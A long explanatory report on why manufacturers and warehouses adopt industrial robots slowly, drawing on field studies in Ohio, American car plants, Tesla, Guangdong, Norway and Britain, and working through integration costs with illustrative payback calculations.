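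Factories can buy new machines without replacing their old ones, which complicates forecasts. A survey would count the shop with the Davenports as a user of advanced CNC machines from the day it bought the first one, even though half of its workers still ran the older equipment. Waldman-Brown told Aeppel that most of the machines the team saw dated from before the 1990s, but many had newer computer controls.

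### The Ohio study

Waldman-Brown's *Redeployment or Robocalypse?* covers the first year of the visits. It draws on interviews with 21 metalworking firms, 19 of them SMEs, and with 14 institutions. Two to four researchers attended each interview, which lasted 90 minutes to six hours. The researchers also toured 13 of the factories. They made no recordings. A lead interviewer wrote a summary within two days, the others added their notes, and they settled disagreements by discussion or by writing to the firm. They asked about replacing workers indirectly, through questions about productivity, because the subject was politically sensitive.

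This study is not independent of the one by Berger and colleagues. The same team did the interviews, Waldman-Brown is an author of both publications, and some of the same people appear in each. For example, an owner complains in both that community colleges are "too busy with flashy stuff." Where the two publications agree, they are therefore consistent accounts of the same interviews rather than separate pieces of evidence.

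Waldman-Brown adds a closer account of why owners buy. At least eight of the 21 firms had bought a machine in the previous seven years that gave them a new automated capability. From their reasons, Waldman-Brown identifies three conditions in which small firms did invest in new technology:

- The technology was well proven and almost certain to pay for itself quickly, ideally within a single anchor job.
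- It caused little disruption to the existing workflow.
- It gave the firm an edge against an immediate outside pressure, such as foreign competition or a customer's demand for better quality.

Waldman-Brown thinks these conditions count against economists' task models, which compare a machine's cost with a worker's. The first condition fits such a model fairly well if the model includes integration and the short life of an order. The third is harder to fit. A shop that buys a welding cell to win work it could not do before compares the cell's cost with the extra revenue, not with the cost of a worker it already employs, so a forecast based only on saved wages would miss the purchase.

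None of the firms had used machine learning. The team encountered only one machine that had it, a prototype metal press. Waldman-Brown argues that a factory could not begin using machine learning to run itself until it had a controllable flow of parts, reliable sensors and all its data in one machine-readable system. No SME in the study had combined its data in this way. Even a large maker of automation equipment, which had fitted sensors to many of its machines years earlier, was only starting to explore the data.

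Engineers at a firm that builds welding robots laughed when the MIT team asked when machine learning would let the robots correct themselves. They cited an image-recognition system that had mistaken a cat for guacamole, which is weak evidence about current systems. Their better argument concerned a badly welded block of metal. Their roboticist listed a dozen possible causes, including the diameter of the wire and the humidity of the room, and the firm's welding experts could not always tell which was responsible. A more capable model would help with that diagnosis, but only if someone had measured the wire and the humidity.

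### Automation in new buildings

Amazon told the team that it introduced its latest automation only in new warehouses. Its transport robots needed predefined tracks, so it would have had to tear apart and rearrange an older building to use them. The older warehouses were half as productive as the automated ones, but Amazon was expanding so fast that it needed to keep all of the older ones in service.

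A company that follows this policy automates at the speed at which it builds. If its capacity grows by a fraction g each year and no old site closes, the automated share after T years is

1 − (1 + g)^(−T)

At 20% growth a year, the share reaches 60% in five years. At 2% growth, it reaches 9% in five years and 18% in ten. A robot with the same advantage over the old method would therefore spread much faster through a fast-growing warehouse business than through a slow-growing branch of manufacturing.

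Two of the manufacturers that Waldman-Brown describes were investing in plants abroad and planned to keep their older Ohio factories running only as long as these made money. One was refitting a mostly disused plant in Mexico, where staff turnover had reached 120% a year, and the other was building a highly automated factory in Romania. An owner outside Ohio said that putting advanced technology into an old factory was "like giving a caveman a rocket ship".

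Large firms also preferred to start afresh. *Factories of the Future* (Helper, Reynolds and colleagues, 2021), a companion study of 12 large manufacturers by members of the same MIT project, describes a tyre maker that normally produced batches of tens of thousands but wanted to make batches of about 75. Its managers built a separate pilot plant for about 15 people because they feared that the established habits of an existing factory would affect the new system. The pilot plant took nearly a year to be ready to make its first tyre.

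Another large firm in that study sells automation equipment and uses it in its own factories. After demand fell sharply in 2016, managers at one of its plants closed some highly automated lines and cut back on robots. The company did not expect to return to that kind of production and planned for small batches and frequent changes. Uncertain orders can therefore make robots a poor investment for a company with plenty of money and engineers, as well as for a family machine shop. Helper and colleagues found that factories with almost no workers were still a distant prospect even for most of these industry leaders.

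### What happened to the workers

Berger and colleagues had first studied 21 of the companies in 2012, and when they returned, all but two had more workers and more business. One of the two had lost its main car-industry customers to offshoring, and the other was close to bankruptcy after a disastrous acquisition. No firm in the Ohio study had dismissed anyone because of automation since 2012.

This happened at the pipe-repair company even though the manager was determined to modernise. The manager told the workers on manual machines to learn the new ones, retire or leave. All but four agreed to learn, and one of the four retired. The other three kept their jobs because the firm still had work for the manual machines.

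Some owners did want fewer workers. A maker of car components whose factory was already highly automated hoped to go from 180 workers to 30 within ten years. In the large companies, about as many managers wanted a factory without people as rejected the idea. One large plant near Boston employed half as many people as it had 20 years earlier, and its manager described the aim as "lights dimmed" rather than "lights out". The German managers told Berger and colleagues that they had already cut every factory job they could over 40 years of automation. They expected the next cuts to come in offices, as did American managers of large and medium-sized firms.

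### Limits of the sample

The researchers could interview only firms that still existed, which weakens their evidence on jobs more than it weakens their count of robots. If shops without robots had been going out of business, robot users would have been unusually common among the survivors, but the team found few. Workers at a firm that had closed, however, would not appear in the study at all, even if an automated competitor had taken its customers. Waldman-Brown recognises that such closures may be a critical cause of unemployment from technology.

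The sample was also skewed towards firms likely to have robots. The original SMEs came from a list of companies that had grown quickly before the financial crisis. Waldman-Brown chose metalworking partly because it had potential for automation, and the team then added three firms known to be leaders in automation. The team approached 43 more Ohio firms, and 13 agreed to an interview. Several declined because they had introduced no new equipment, so those that accepted were probably more advanced than average.

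In other respects the sample is a weak basis for national claims, because it is small and consists mostly of metalworking firms in a few parts of three states. Berger and colleagues also count the firms inconsistently, giving 34 SMEs, 21 of them revisited, in the main text but 27 revisited firms and 18 new ones in an appendix. A larger survey, of 428 establishments, suggests that robots are spreading more than the visits indicated. *Disparities in robot adoption among U.S. manufacturers* finds that the early users were mainly large plants in the car industry but that robots have begun to reach smaller ones. Jeff Burnstein, president of the robot industry's trade association, likewise told Aeppel that small and medium-sized companies had more robots than ever before.

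Ohio's unemployment rate was 4–5%, and firms that could not find enough workers had little reason to dismiss any. The absence of layoffs in 2018 and 2019 is therefore a poor guide to what firms would do in a recession. The labour shortage should also have made robots more attractive, so it is striking that firms bought so few.

Low wages are another possible explanation. Many of the employers who complained of a shortage paid close to the minimum wage and offered no training. One company cut its annual turnover from 50% to 10% by raising pay and training people better. In the earlier example of a shop whose loading job lasts ten years, a robot costs 27.5 cents a part, including integration, and a worker paid $30 an hour costs 50 cents. If the worker is paid $16 an hour and still loads 60 parts an hour, the cost falls to just under 27 cents a part, and the robot no longer saves money.

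The interviews cannot separate the effect of wages from that of integration. A forecaster would want to know which matters more, because rising wages would bring robots into these shops without any advance in technology. The managers talked mostly about the size and length of orders, which suggests higher pay alone would not be enough for many of them. Gent did not buy robots despite having a good use for them and money to spend.

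### Factory visits since 2020

Berger and Benjamin Armstrong returned to the subject in *The Puzzle of the Missing Robots* (2022). MIT OpenCourseWare's *Autonomous Systems and Robotics* (2026) lists it among peer-reviewed cases commissioned for teaching undergraduates, so it is not a second round of evidence.

The MIT researchers have since put more weight on low wages. Armstrong, Bonvillian and Berger (2021) write that American manufacturing needs to escape a "low-technology, low-wage equilibrium". In an interview with Owens (2025), Berger described Cleveland metalworking companies that still used milling machines from the 1940s, had no robots or 3D printers, and offered $13 an hour unless a new Amazon warehouse forced them to pay $15. Berger also said that factories used AI very little, mainly for visual quality checks and for predicting when machines need maintenance. This is bleaker than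 the 2020 study, where a shop with 1940s machines also had new CNC machines and a growing workforce.

The publication list of the MIT Industrial Performance Center, which runs to April 2026, includes no study based on return visits to the firms of 2018–2020. The centre has since surveyed more than 9,000 workers about automation and studied how companies use generative AI. Factory visits have resumed under MIT's Initiative for New Manufacturing, which began in 2025. Manufacturing Dive, a trade publication, reports that the initiative's researchers have visited plants in Iowa, Ohio and Wisconsin and travelled to Shenzhen in China. MIT MechE's *MIT's Initiative for New Manufacturing builds momentum* (2026) mentions a programme of factory visits led by Armstrong and eight white papers planned for June 2026, but gives no new count of robots.

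Researchers could test several of the managers' explanations by returning to the original firms. The roofing-parts maker may have won an order large enough to justify a robot, or may have bought one without such an order because robots had become easier to reprogram. Researchers could also check whether the owner who hoped to cut 180 jobs to 30 by about 2028 succeeds.

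## Field studies of carmakers, warehouses and factories outside the United States

Most of the manufacturers the MIT team visited were small, and many had short production runs and few engineers. If these conditions explain why they bought so few robots, robots should spread more easily among companies with long production runs, high wages or government support. Researchers and journalists have followed automation at all these kinds of companies, in American car plants and warehouses and in southern China, Norway and Britain. Some automated quickly, but others met some of the same difficulties as the Ohio shops despite having far more money.

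### American carmakers and their suppliers

Carmaking suits robots because a plant makes the same parts in large numbers for years. Helper, Martins and Seamans (2017) report in *Value Migration and Industry 4.0* that the American car industry had 1,091 robots per 10,000 workers in 2012, while other industries averaged 76. For the study, which they presented at the American Economic Association's 2018 meeting, they toured plants and interviewed managers and engineers at two carmakers and eight parts suppliers in 2016 and 2017. They also visited a small robot maker and two integrators, and spoke to three more by phone.

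Carmakers have used robots widely in their welding and body shops since the 1990s, but their suppliers have far fewer. For a 2011 survey of the industry, researchers visited about 20 second-tier suppliers, which sell parts to the carmakers' direct suppliers. Only one had robots, though more had single-purpose machines such as transfer presses.

Helper and colleagues trace this partly to the way American carmakers buy parts. They traditionally gave short contracts to several competing suppliers of each part, and the firms that survived had low overheads and little technical ability. About a quarter of the small suppliers in the 2011 survey employed no engineers. An integrator described installing automated equipment at a company that paid its workers $8 an hour and had no maintenance department. The equipment soon broke. That company was a third-tier supplier to Honda, so the problem extended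 beyond Detroit's suppliers.

The study contrasts two approaches to automation. In "mass production", which it associates with American manufacturers, engineers plan the work, and workers or machines carry it out. Managers make a few large changes and tend to see a robot as a replacement for a worker. In "pragmatism", which it associates with Japanese manufacturers, managers make frequent small changes, expect problems, and rely on the people who run the machines to solve them. Toyota removed some robots from its factories in 2014 because too much automation was depriving the company of these workers' practical knowledge.

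A purchasing director at a Japanese carmaker gave the example of a robot that placed nuts in a plastic mould. To shorten the cycle, the staff planned to put the nuts beside the mould, so the arm would not have to return to its base each time, and to open the mould only as far as the arm needed. The director doubted that anyone could work out the distances without standing next to the machine. Improvements like these raise a robot's output after installation, so a forecaster who assumes it will always run at its first-day speed will underestimate what a well-run plant gets from it.

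The approaches do not divide neatly by country. For *Digital Transformation of the Italian and US Automotive Supply Chains*, Colombari, Geuna and colleagues surveyed car suppliers in both countries and found firms of both types in each country.

One American supplier with about 50 employees shows how a small firm can automate successfully. It hired a controls engineer in 2013 and bought other skills from integrators, because it needed three specialisms for only about 200 hours a year. Its robots need new programs only every few years, when a car model changes. The chief executive expected a robot working three shifts to pay for itself in less than a year, which is plausible for a firm with steady work. The loading robot in the earlier example broke even after 8,000 hours, which takes four years on one shift but 16 months on three.

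This firm also went from no inspection cameras to between 10 and 12 in 2017. Its managers said that automation had become much easier for small firms because robots were simpler to program and integrators could help. But a trade association's technical director said that most of its members automated for a specific product, such as a large order, and that contract manufacturers were a "much harder sell". This matches what the MIT team heard about anchor jobs.

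### Tesla and the Model 3

When Tesla began making the Model 3, its first mass-market car, it had money, engineers and a chief executive, Elon Musk, who wanted as many robots as possible. In November 2017 Musk said on a conference call that Tesla was pushing its robots to their limits and that "if you can see the robot move, it's too slow", according to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database. Tesla planned to make 2,500 Model 3s a week by the end of March 2018, but it was making about 2,000, according to another report in the database, and still hoped to reach 5,000 by the middle of the year.

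In April Musk admitted that Tesla had relied too heavily on robots and said it was turning back to people (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'*). His main example was a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" that did not work and had been removed. The belts were part of the system around the robots, so this was at least partly a failure of integration. Tesla had earlier blamed the shortfall on delays in making batteries, so automation was not the only cause.

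Other carmakers could have predicted some of the trouble. BloombergQuint's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3* quotes Max Warburton, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, who had warned a month earlier that it was a "fallacy" to think Tesla could automate most of the work. He said many companies had tried to automate final assembly, when workers fit parts into the painted body, and that it "doesn't work". CleanTechnica's *Highly Automated Tesla Model 3 Production Ramp Just Too Highly Automated* (2018) cites Jeffrey Liker, an expert on Toyota, who said the company had a similar experience in the late 1970s when it automated too much too quickly.

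Tesla had enough money to install machines before it knew whether they would work, so it could buy them without delay, but it still had difficulty getting them to work. Small suppliers often need a guaranteed order before they will buy a robot, which protects them from this kind of mistake.

### Warehouses during the pandemic

*Working With Robots in a Post-Pandemic World* (Beane and Brynjolfsson, 2020) found that warehouses were not buying large numbers of robots, as many commentators had expected when online orders rose sharply in spring 2020 and workers had to stay apart. Beane and Brynjolfsson were following AI-enabled robots that can pick a changing mix of goods out of a bin, which older robots could not do. Their sample had reached more than twenty American companies, according to UC Santa Barbara, Beane's university. They watched installations from the start and interviewed managers,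 engineers and front-line workers in warehousing, parcel handling, food preparation and similar work.

Successful adaptation was rare. Beane and Brynjolfsson expected this, because companies usually need more time and money than planned to find productive uses for a new kind of automation. They call the result a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips while a firm reorganises, then rises.

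Warehouses did buy other machines. Managers wanted "plug-and-play" equipment, such as modular conveyors, sorting machines and automatic vehicles that carry goods around the building. This equipment arrives on a pallet or two, and a company can set it up over a weekend. A system that stores and retrieves goods for a whole warehouse could cost $10 million and require ten months of work before it started running. Managers refused such projects while orders were surging. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that employees also objected to large systems because the equipment could not be moved and would disrupt a running operation.

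Some companies could have used a robot to sort goods four times as fast, but the rest of the warehouse could not supply them that fast. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that the companies would first have to change five earlier processes, which takes years. If a robot can sort 4,000 items an hour but receives only 1,000, its cost per item is four times what it would be at full speed. The robot might still replace a worker, but the warehouse would not ship more goods than before.

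Suppliers of plug-and-play machines often had to send staff to keep the equipment running, so they served customers they already knew. Those customers bought most of the available stock, and new buyers had to wait.

Some of the warehouse managers would accept a robot that was only 85% as fast and as good as a person, because workers were hard to find and often left for other warehouses nearby. A forecaster who compares only the cost per item would miss these purchases.

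The study covers an early stage of the technology. The researchers deliberately chose companies developing the newest systems, and Beane said in 2020 that no robot arm was yet doing unpredictable work accurately enough to give a business a reliable return. Better AI would make the arms more accurate, but it would not by itself speed up the five earlier processes.

### Factories in Guangdong

Conditions in Guangdong, the southern province that produced about a quarter of China's exports in 2018, favoured robot adoption. Its factories were short of workers, and Chinese wages had risen by an average of 12% a year since 2001, according to MIT Technology Review. From 2014 local governments also offered to refund part of the price of automated equipment.

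In late 2015, Naubahar Sharif and Yu Huang studied eight firms that used robots and four that supplied them in Dongguan, a city with more than 80,000 manufacturers. They observed the work and interviewed staff, including some dismissed because of automation. In *Upgrading the Workshop of the World*, they describe several fast changes. One factory cut its production lines from 20 workers to three and moved the others to quality control. Huang reports in *Robot Threat or Robot Dividend?* that the number of line workers fell by between 67% and 85% in the four firms that had figures from before and after automation.

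A helmet maker spent 4.5 million yuan, cut its workforce from 93 to 36 and doubled its productivity. If each of the 57 workers cut would have earned 4,500 yuan a month, a typical starting wage at another Guangdong firm in 2018, the saved wages covered the investment in about a year and a half. It is unclear, however, what "productivity" means here. If it means output per worker, total output fell by almost a quarter, and some of the saving came from making fewer helmets.

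*Little to Lose* (Wu and Sun, 2025) is the largest field study. Wu and Sun interviewed managers and workers from 76 companies, visited 34 factories, and surveyed more than 600 firms and 2,400 workers in 19 cities. The fieldwork seems to date from about 2018. In the survey, 43% of firms had bought new technology for automation, and 36% of workers said that their department had introduced industrial robots. Yet production at most of the sites was "semi-automatic at best", because robots took over only certain tasks.

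Despite these large reductions on the line, 87% of the firms said that automation had not led them to dismiss anyone. High turnover helps explain this. One maker of car electronics lost 50–60% of its production workers every year. At 55% a year, a line of 20 workers would shrink to nine after one year and four after two if the firm replaced none of them. Wu and Sun did not interview people who had lost their jobs, but about 90% of the firms reported labour shortages, so many of those people could probably find other work.

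#### Subsidies and exaggeration

The refunds were usually 10–30% of the purchase price. When managers explained to Wu and Sun why they had automated, they cited rising output, competition and labour shortages more often than refunds. A manager at one multinational said the company would have automated without a refund, and the owner of a machinery company did not apply for one because of the paperwork. Sharif and Huang (2019), in *Industrial automation in China's "Workshop of the World"*, also found that subsidies played only a minor role in Dongguan. Integration costs may be one reason. If a robot is a quarter of the installed cost and the refund covers only the robot, a 30% refund lowers the total by 7.5%.

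Lei (2022), in *Upgrading China through Automation*, found by contrast that local governments in Guangdong had set numerical targets for automation, and that most electronics manufacturers exaggerated what robots could do to receive money and official recognition. Lei interviewed 92 officials, managers and workers there between 2017 and 2019. Than (2021), summarizing the research, reports that some companies installed more robots after receiving subsidies, then found that the robots could not assemble delicate parts. Products also changed so often that engineers had to keep redesigning the lines.

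The findings on subsidies are compatible, because a refund may make little difference to a firm that already has a good use for a robot but encourage another firm to buy one it hardly uses. Lei's interviews are also a reason to be cautious about surveys in which Chinese firms report their own automation. Wu and Sun's 43% could be affected, because they distributed their survey through a government bureau.

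#### Foxconn and new factories

Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, is a good test of whether high production volume is enough to make robots worthwhile. Its founder predicted in 2011 that it would install one million robots in three years. It installed about 40,000 robots and hundreds of thousands of other automated machines, and still had a million workers, according to He in *Foxconn hits bumps in road to full automation*. The company said that people were cheaper and adapted more easily to short-lived products.

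High volume spreads the cost of designing a workcell, because a company that makes millions of phones can design it once and copy it. But the company still has to pay for equipment and installation on every line, and it has to recover that money before the next model requires a new workcell. A drinks plant that fills the same bottle for ten years has much longer to recover its spending.

One Foxconn plant shrank from 11,000 workers to 5,000 in three years while it was automating, according to DigiChina's *Human Resources Both Drive and Limit China's Push for Automation*. But Lei's managers cautioned that demand for labour in Guangdong had fallen mainly because companies moved production to countries such as Vietnam, so a smaller workforce does not always mean that robots replaced workers.

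New factories can automate more. The carmaker Chang'an opened a plant in 2024 that can in theory run without human labour and makes cars at 20% lower cost than traditional methods, according to CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*. The company designed the building around the machines, which avoids the disruption that deterred American warehouse managers.

### Food and drink plants in Norway and Britain

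Food and drink plants show the strengths and limits of robots, which handle bottles easily but sandwiches badly. For *Food for thought*, Lloyd and Payne (2021) toured the production lines of three plants in Norway and two in Britain in 2018 and 2019. They interviewed 36 people, including managers, engineers, union representatives and machine operators. All five plants produced large volumes and used robots, mostly for packing and stacking goods on pallets.

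The Norwegian plants installed their first robots in the 1980s or 1990s, and the British plants did so only in the mid-2010s. Norwegian managers and unions both said the plants automated because high pay would otherwise drive production abroad. Workers earned £22–25 an hour at the Norwegian plants, £12.50 at the British drinks plant and less than £9 at the British sandwich factory. A maintenance engineer at the sandwich factory said the factory had no real need for automation because labour had been cheap and plentiful.

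At the British drinks plant, 60 people packed bottles by hand, most of them agency workers on the minimum wage of £8.21. Robots could have reduced this to eight, but the production manager said the savings did not yet justify the cost. If each person worked 1,800 hours a year, robots would have saved about £770,000 a year in wages. At £22 an hour, they would have saved about £2.1 million. The same robot system could therefore be a poor investment in Britain and a very good one in Norway.

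High pay does not remove every obstacle to automation. The sandwich factory used eight robots to put packed sandwiches into boxes, but its managers could not buy a machine that met the hygiene rules and could handle the food itself. They had to help design grippers, which took a "huge" amount of time. A Norwegian confectionery plant still did not trust automated quality checks on sticky products of different shapes. It also rejected one new technology because the licence cost more than the plant expected to save.

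Norwegian unions did not try to stop the robots. At one drinks company, the Norwegian union decided to support automation in exchange for training and minimum staffing levels, after the company had closed a plant in another country where workers went on strike over new technology. The union also had seats on the committees that planned new technology. At the confectionery plant, machine operators joined project groups that visited suppliers and recommended equipment. The British plants had no unions and gave production workers no part in these decisions.

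These comparisons are limited because the plants made different products and Lloyd and Payne chose plants that already had robots. They reached the Norwegian plants through the food workers' union, which probably favoured places where unions and managers got on well. Norwegian manufacturing as a whole had relatively few robots, partly because most firms are small, so high wages alone do not lead to widespread robot use. Their later paper, *Digitalisation, unions and 'country-effect'* (2025), examines how national institutions and the strength of a workplace's union affect the union's influence over new technology.

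### Which obstacles recur

The table compares the conditions in each group of companies.

| Companies | What favoured robots | What held them back |
|---|---|---|
| American car-parts suppliers | Long production runs, scarce workers | Few engineers, poor maintenance, insecure contracts |
| Tesla, 2017–18 | Money, engineers, a determined chief executive | Conveyors that did not work, difficult final assembly |
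| American warehouses, 2020 | Surging orders, scarce workers | Changing goods, slow earlier processes, fear of disruption |
| Guangdong factories | Scarce workers, rising wages, subsidies | Delicate products, short product lives |
| Norwegian food and drink plants | High pay, long production runs, union support | Remaining tasks too difficult or too expensive |
| British food and drink plants | Large volumes, growing difficulty in hiring | Low pay, food that robots could not handle |

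Almost everywhere, including in rich companies, robots struggle with objects that vary, bend or break, and a company has to change the work around a robot before it gets the full benefit. Better AI should help more with handling difficult objects than with reorganizing the work. Subsidies for buying robots do little to help with reorganization, which depends on engineers, spare time and a willingness to interrupt production.

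Short orders are a problem for many small manufacturers, and large companies such as Foxconn face a similar problem when their products change often. A lack of engineers and maintenance staff is more typical of small suppliers. It occurs outside the United States too, although American carmakers' short contracts seem to have made it worse. Britain installs fewer robots than any other G7 country, and the Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *The UK is good at building robots* (2026) lists causes similar to those the MIT team found: small batches, small firms and pride in keeping old machines running. In October 2026, the British government announced £40 million for eight centres that will advise companies on using robots. Mike Wilson, of the Manufacturing Technology Centre, thinks this is too little.

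Low pay held back robot adoption in Britain, but factories in Guangdong paid even less and bought many robots because they lacked workers who would stay. Managers in American warehouses had the same problem and were willing to accept a slower machine because of it. A forecaster therefore needs to know how hard a job is to fill as well as what it pays.

Opposition from workers hardly slowed adoption in any of these studies. Norwegian unions negotiated over the terms, and most Chinese workers welcomed machines that made their jobs safer and less tiring. Labour institutions affected what happened to workers more than whether companies bought robots.

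When a robot suits a job, it can replace most of the workers on a line, in both high-wage and low-wage countries. One Norwegian drinks plant replaced 120 packers with 18 machine operators in 2011, a cut of 85%, and the confectionery plant reduced a line from 21 people to six, a cut of 71%. The cuts at Huang's four Chinese firms fell in almost the same range. But whole plants change more slowly, because managers automate one line at a time and some tasks remain manual. The confectionery plant had been using robots since the early 1980s. Its employment fell from 900 in the 1990s to 250 by the time of the visits, an average decline of roughly 5% a year, mostly because of automation.

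## What it costs to put a robot to work

In a German plant that Berger and colleagues visited, a robot packed leaf blowers. It lifted each 45-pound tool off a conveyor belt, turned it over for a worker to inspect, and lowered it into a cardboard box. Besides the robot, the plant needed the conveyor, a control system, a camera and a fence or screen to protect people nearby.

Because of this equipment and the work of connecting it, managers estimate that the robot itself accounts for only about a quarter of the installed cost. Tom Ryden, executive director of the robotics organisation MassRobotics, confirmed that figure.

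### The robot's share of the bill

Other estimates of the robot's share of the installed cost range from about a sixth to 40%. A large robot maker that also works as an integrator told Sanneman and colleagues that integration costs four to five times as much as the robot. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, estimates of robot sales leave out software, peripherals and engineering, and including them would triple the size of the market. *Industrial Robot Integration*, an undated guide on a vendor's website, puts the arm and its controller at 30–40% of the installed cost.

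The most detailed figures cover one job, spot welding in the car industry. BCG put the average cost of a complete system at $182,000 in 2005 and $133,000 in 2014. The robot and its software made up about $33,000 of the 2014 total, or about a quarter.

| Estimate | Robot's share of installed cost | Installed cost of a $50,000 robot at that share |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker interviewed by Sanneman and colleagues | 17–20% | $250,000–300,000 |
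| Managers interviewed by Berger and colleagues | About 25% | $200,000 |
| BCG, spot welding in 2014 | About 25% | $200,000 |
| The Robot Report, whole market | About 33% | $150,000 |
| *Industrial Robot Integration* | 30–40% | $125,000–167,000 |

Most of these estimates are rules of thumb from people who sell or buy robots, and the robot maker with the highest estimate of integration costs also sells integration. It is unclear whether any of the estimates include the output a factory loses while it gets a new cell working. They probably differ partly because a simple loading job needs less engineering than an assembly line.

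BCG's figures also show that integration can get cheaper. Between 2005 and 2014, the cost of systems engineering, which includes programming and installation, fell from $81,000 to $46,000. The robot's own cost fell by fewer dollars, from $55,000 to $33,000, while the cost of peripherals such as safety barriers and sensors rose from $33,000 to $45,000. But these figures are for spot-welding systems, which carmakers have bought in large numbers for decades, so their integrators have had plenty of practice. A small shop's first workcell may not have become cheaper in the same way.

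### What the rest of the money buys

Sanneman and colleagues interviewed senior managers, engineers and research directors at nine organisations in Germany, France and Italy. Four of the organisations made robots, two were applied research institutes, and three were multinational manufacturers: a carmaker, a maker of industrial electronics, and a maker of power tools and appliances. The sample was small and included no line workers. But all nine organisations knew robots well, so inexperience does not explain the difficulties they described.

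The work begins with designing the cell. The electronics maker thought that automating without a computer simulation, which can show whether the arm will hit anything, was too risky in many cases. It said detailed digital models could cut integration from several weeks to a few days. The appliance maker had a 3D model of an entire production line but found that simulations did not yet shorten integration, because they did not match reality closely enough.

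Grippers and tooling take 10–20% of the installed cost, according to *Industrial Robot Integration*, and the fixtures that hold and present parts take another 10–15%. The appliance maker said that a new part often means redesigning the whole workcell around a new gripper. Its robots had trouble with soft objects and even with screws. The electronics maker's parts are light, so it could 3D-print a cheaper gripper to suit each one. But it still had to pay for inlays to hold the parts in position in their boxes, which it considered a waste of money.

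Better cameras could make some of those inlays unnecessary, because a robot that can find a part does not need it in a fixed position. But the appliance maker's vision system stopped working after small changes to the parts, and the company said a slight change in the factory's lighting can have the same effect. A small robot start-up always tried touch sensors before cameras.

These complaints date from 2020 or earlier, and machine vision has improved a great deal since then. But newer AI models for controlling robots still have gaps. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 such models against 149 industrial criteria, with a language model doing much of the scoring, and found that even the best met only a fraction of the criteria. Trials in working factories, covered in a later section, are a better test of whether these models lower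 costs.

Programming was expensive partly because every robot maker had its own language. One maker counted 17 to 20 in use. Customers wanted a common standard, but another maker explained that companies have little reason to adopt one, because their arms are now much alike and the interface sets their products apart. Cobots came with graphical tools meant to make programming easier. The appliance maker found cobots easier to program for simple tasks but harder for complicated ones. The carmaker said that some of the new easy-to-program systems had not made integration faster, because the arms were not robust enough for its lines.

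Safety costs depend on the whole cell, even with a cobot. In the European Union, the integrator has to certify the complete system. The electronics maker used cobots almost exclusively, but kept all of them behind Plexiglass because the parts they handled had sharp edges. It still liked cobots because its engineers could stand next to the arms while testing a new cell.

The robot must also exchange signals with the machines around it. Each maker of industrial controllers has its own communication protocol, and many factories run equipment older than the current protocols. Once everything is connected, the manufacturer and the integrator often spend a long time adjusting the line before it runs properly. The carmaker expected a robot to run roughly 24 hours a day, seven days a week, for at least seven years, and the appliance maker said that "every minute that a robot is not moving is money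 out the window."

A factory faces these costs again whenever its product changes. The carmaker said that when it takes down a production line, scrapping all the robots is often cheaper than reusing them. Robot makers design their arms to last at least 16,000 hours, and some last 80,000, so a factory may be throwing away machines with years of use left. Because the company already owns the old arms, scrapping them is cheaper only if the extra work of refitting an arm costs more than buying a new one.

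Some large companies reduce these costs by doing the integration themselves. The electronics maker saw its dependence on integrators as a liability, and other companies said there were too few integrators to meet demand. The electronics maker's engineers had no background in integration and were slow and made mistakes at first, but the company thought the knowledge was worth it. It was also standardising the hardware in its robot cells so that its plants around the world could share designs. A machine shop with 50 workers can reuse a design only in its own later jobs.

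### Payback at two imaginary plants

The earlier loading example assumed that a shop has to pay for integration all over again with every new product. A plant may instead keep its workcell and pay a smaller sum to adapt it. The time the plant takes to get its money back is then

Payback in years = K / (uS − nC − M)

K is the workcell's installed cost, S is what it would save in a year of full use, and u is the fraction of full use it actually gets. The plant switches the cell to a different product n times a year, at a cost of C each time, and spends M a year on upkeep.

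As an illustration, two plants each buy the same workcell for $200,000, of which $50,000 is for the robot. At full use, the cell would save $120,000 a year before changeovers and upkeep. Each changeover costs $10,000, and upkeep costs $10,000 a year. The first plant has steady work, so it uses the cell fully and changes products once a year. It saves a net $100,000 a year and recovers its investment in two years. The second is a high-mix plant that uses the cell half the time and changes products four times a year. It saves $60,000 a year before changeovers and upkeep but only $10,000 after them, so payback takes 20 years.

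| Change in cost | Steady plant | High-mix plant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 20 years |
| Robot at half price | 1.75 years | 17.5 years |
| Robot free | 1.5 years | 15 years |
| Integration at half cost | 1.25 years | 12.5 years |
| Changeovers at half cost | 1.9 years | 6.7 years |
| Integration and changeovers at half cost | 1.2 years | 4.2 years |

Even a free robot would be a poor investment for the high-mix plant. Cheaper changeovers help it most because they raise the amount it keeps each year from $10,000 to $30,000. If the plant needed a fifth changeover each year at the original cost, it would keep nothing and never recover its investment.

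Falling hardware prices are a poor guide to robot adoption because the price of the arm often makes little difference to plants without robots.

A fall in integration costs could have a much larger effect than a fall in robot prices. Suppose firms will buy a workcell only if it pays for itself within three years. At the original costs, a cell that is fully used meets that condition with up to four changeovers a year. Halving the price of the robot raises the limit to five. Halving the cost of integration and changeovers raises it to 13, so a plant that changes products every month would buy. If many plants change products between five and 13 times a year, they would become potential customers at about the same time, after years in which cheaper robots had attracted few of them.

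They could not all install robots at once, because integrators are scarce. If the two plants wanted payback within three to six months, as some small manufacturers do, neither would buy a robot in any of the cases in the table.

The formula's savings term, S, also has to cover more than labour costs. Companies told Sanneman and colleagues that they automate to improve quality, save floor space and spare ageing workers heavy lifting, as well as to cut labour costs. An Arizona firm in the study by Berger and colleagues bought a robot for nickel plating, which is hazardous to health. The firm had been sending the parts to a subcontractor and waiting 14 to 28 days to get them back, so S would have to include the time saved.

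In its 2015 forecast, BCG assumed such a threshold for each industry and country. But two plants in the same industry and town can have very different values of u and n, so they will reach the threshold at different times. BCG's five common robot setups probably describe the steady plant better than the high-mix one.

### The same question for computer vision

Most estimates of exposure to AI, including Frey and Osborne's 47%, leave out cost. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) added the costs for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In one example, a bakery employs five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that did all the checking would save the bakery around $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost.

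To extend this calculation to the whole economy, Svanberg and colleagues searched the O\*NET database by hand and found 414 tasks in American non-farm businesses that a vision system might do. For each task, they asked an average of about nine people who knew it how accurate the work has to be. Required accuracy has a large effect on cost because the amount of training data a system needs rises steeply with it.

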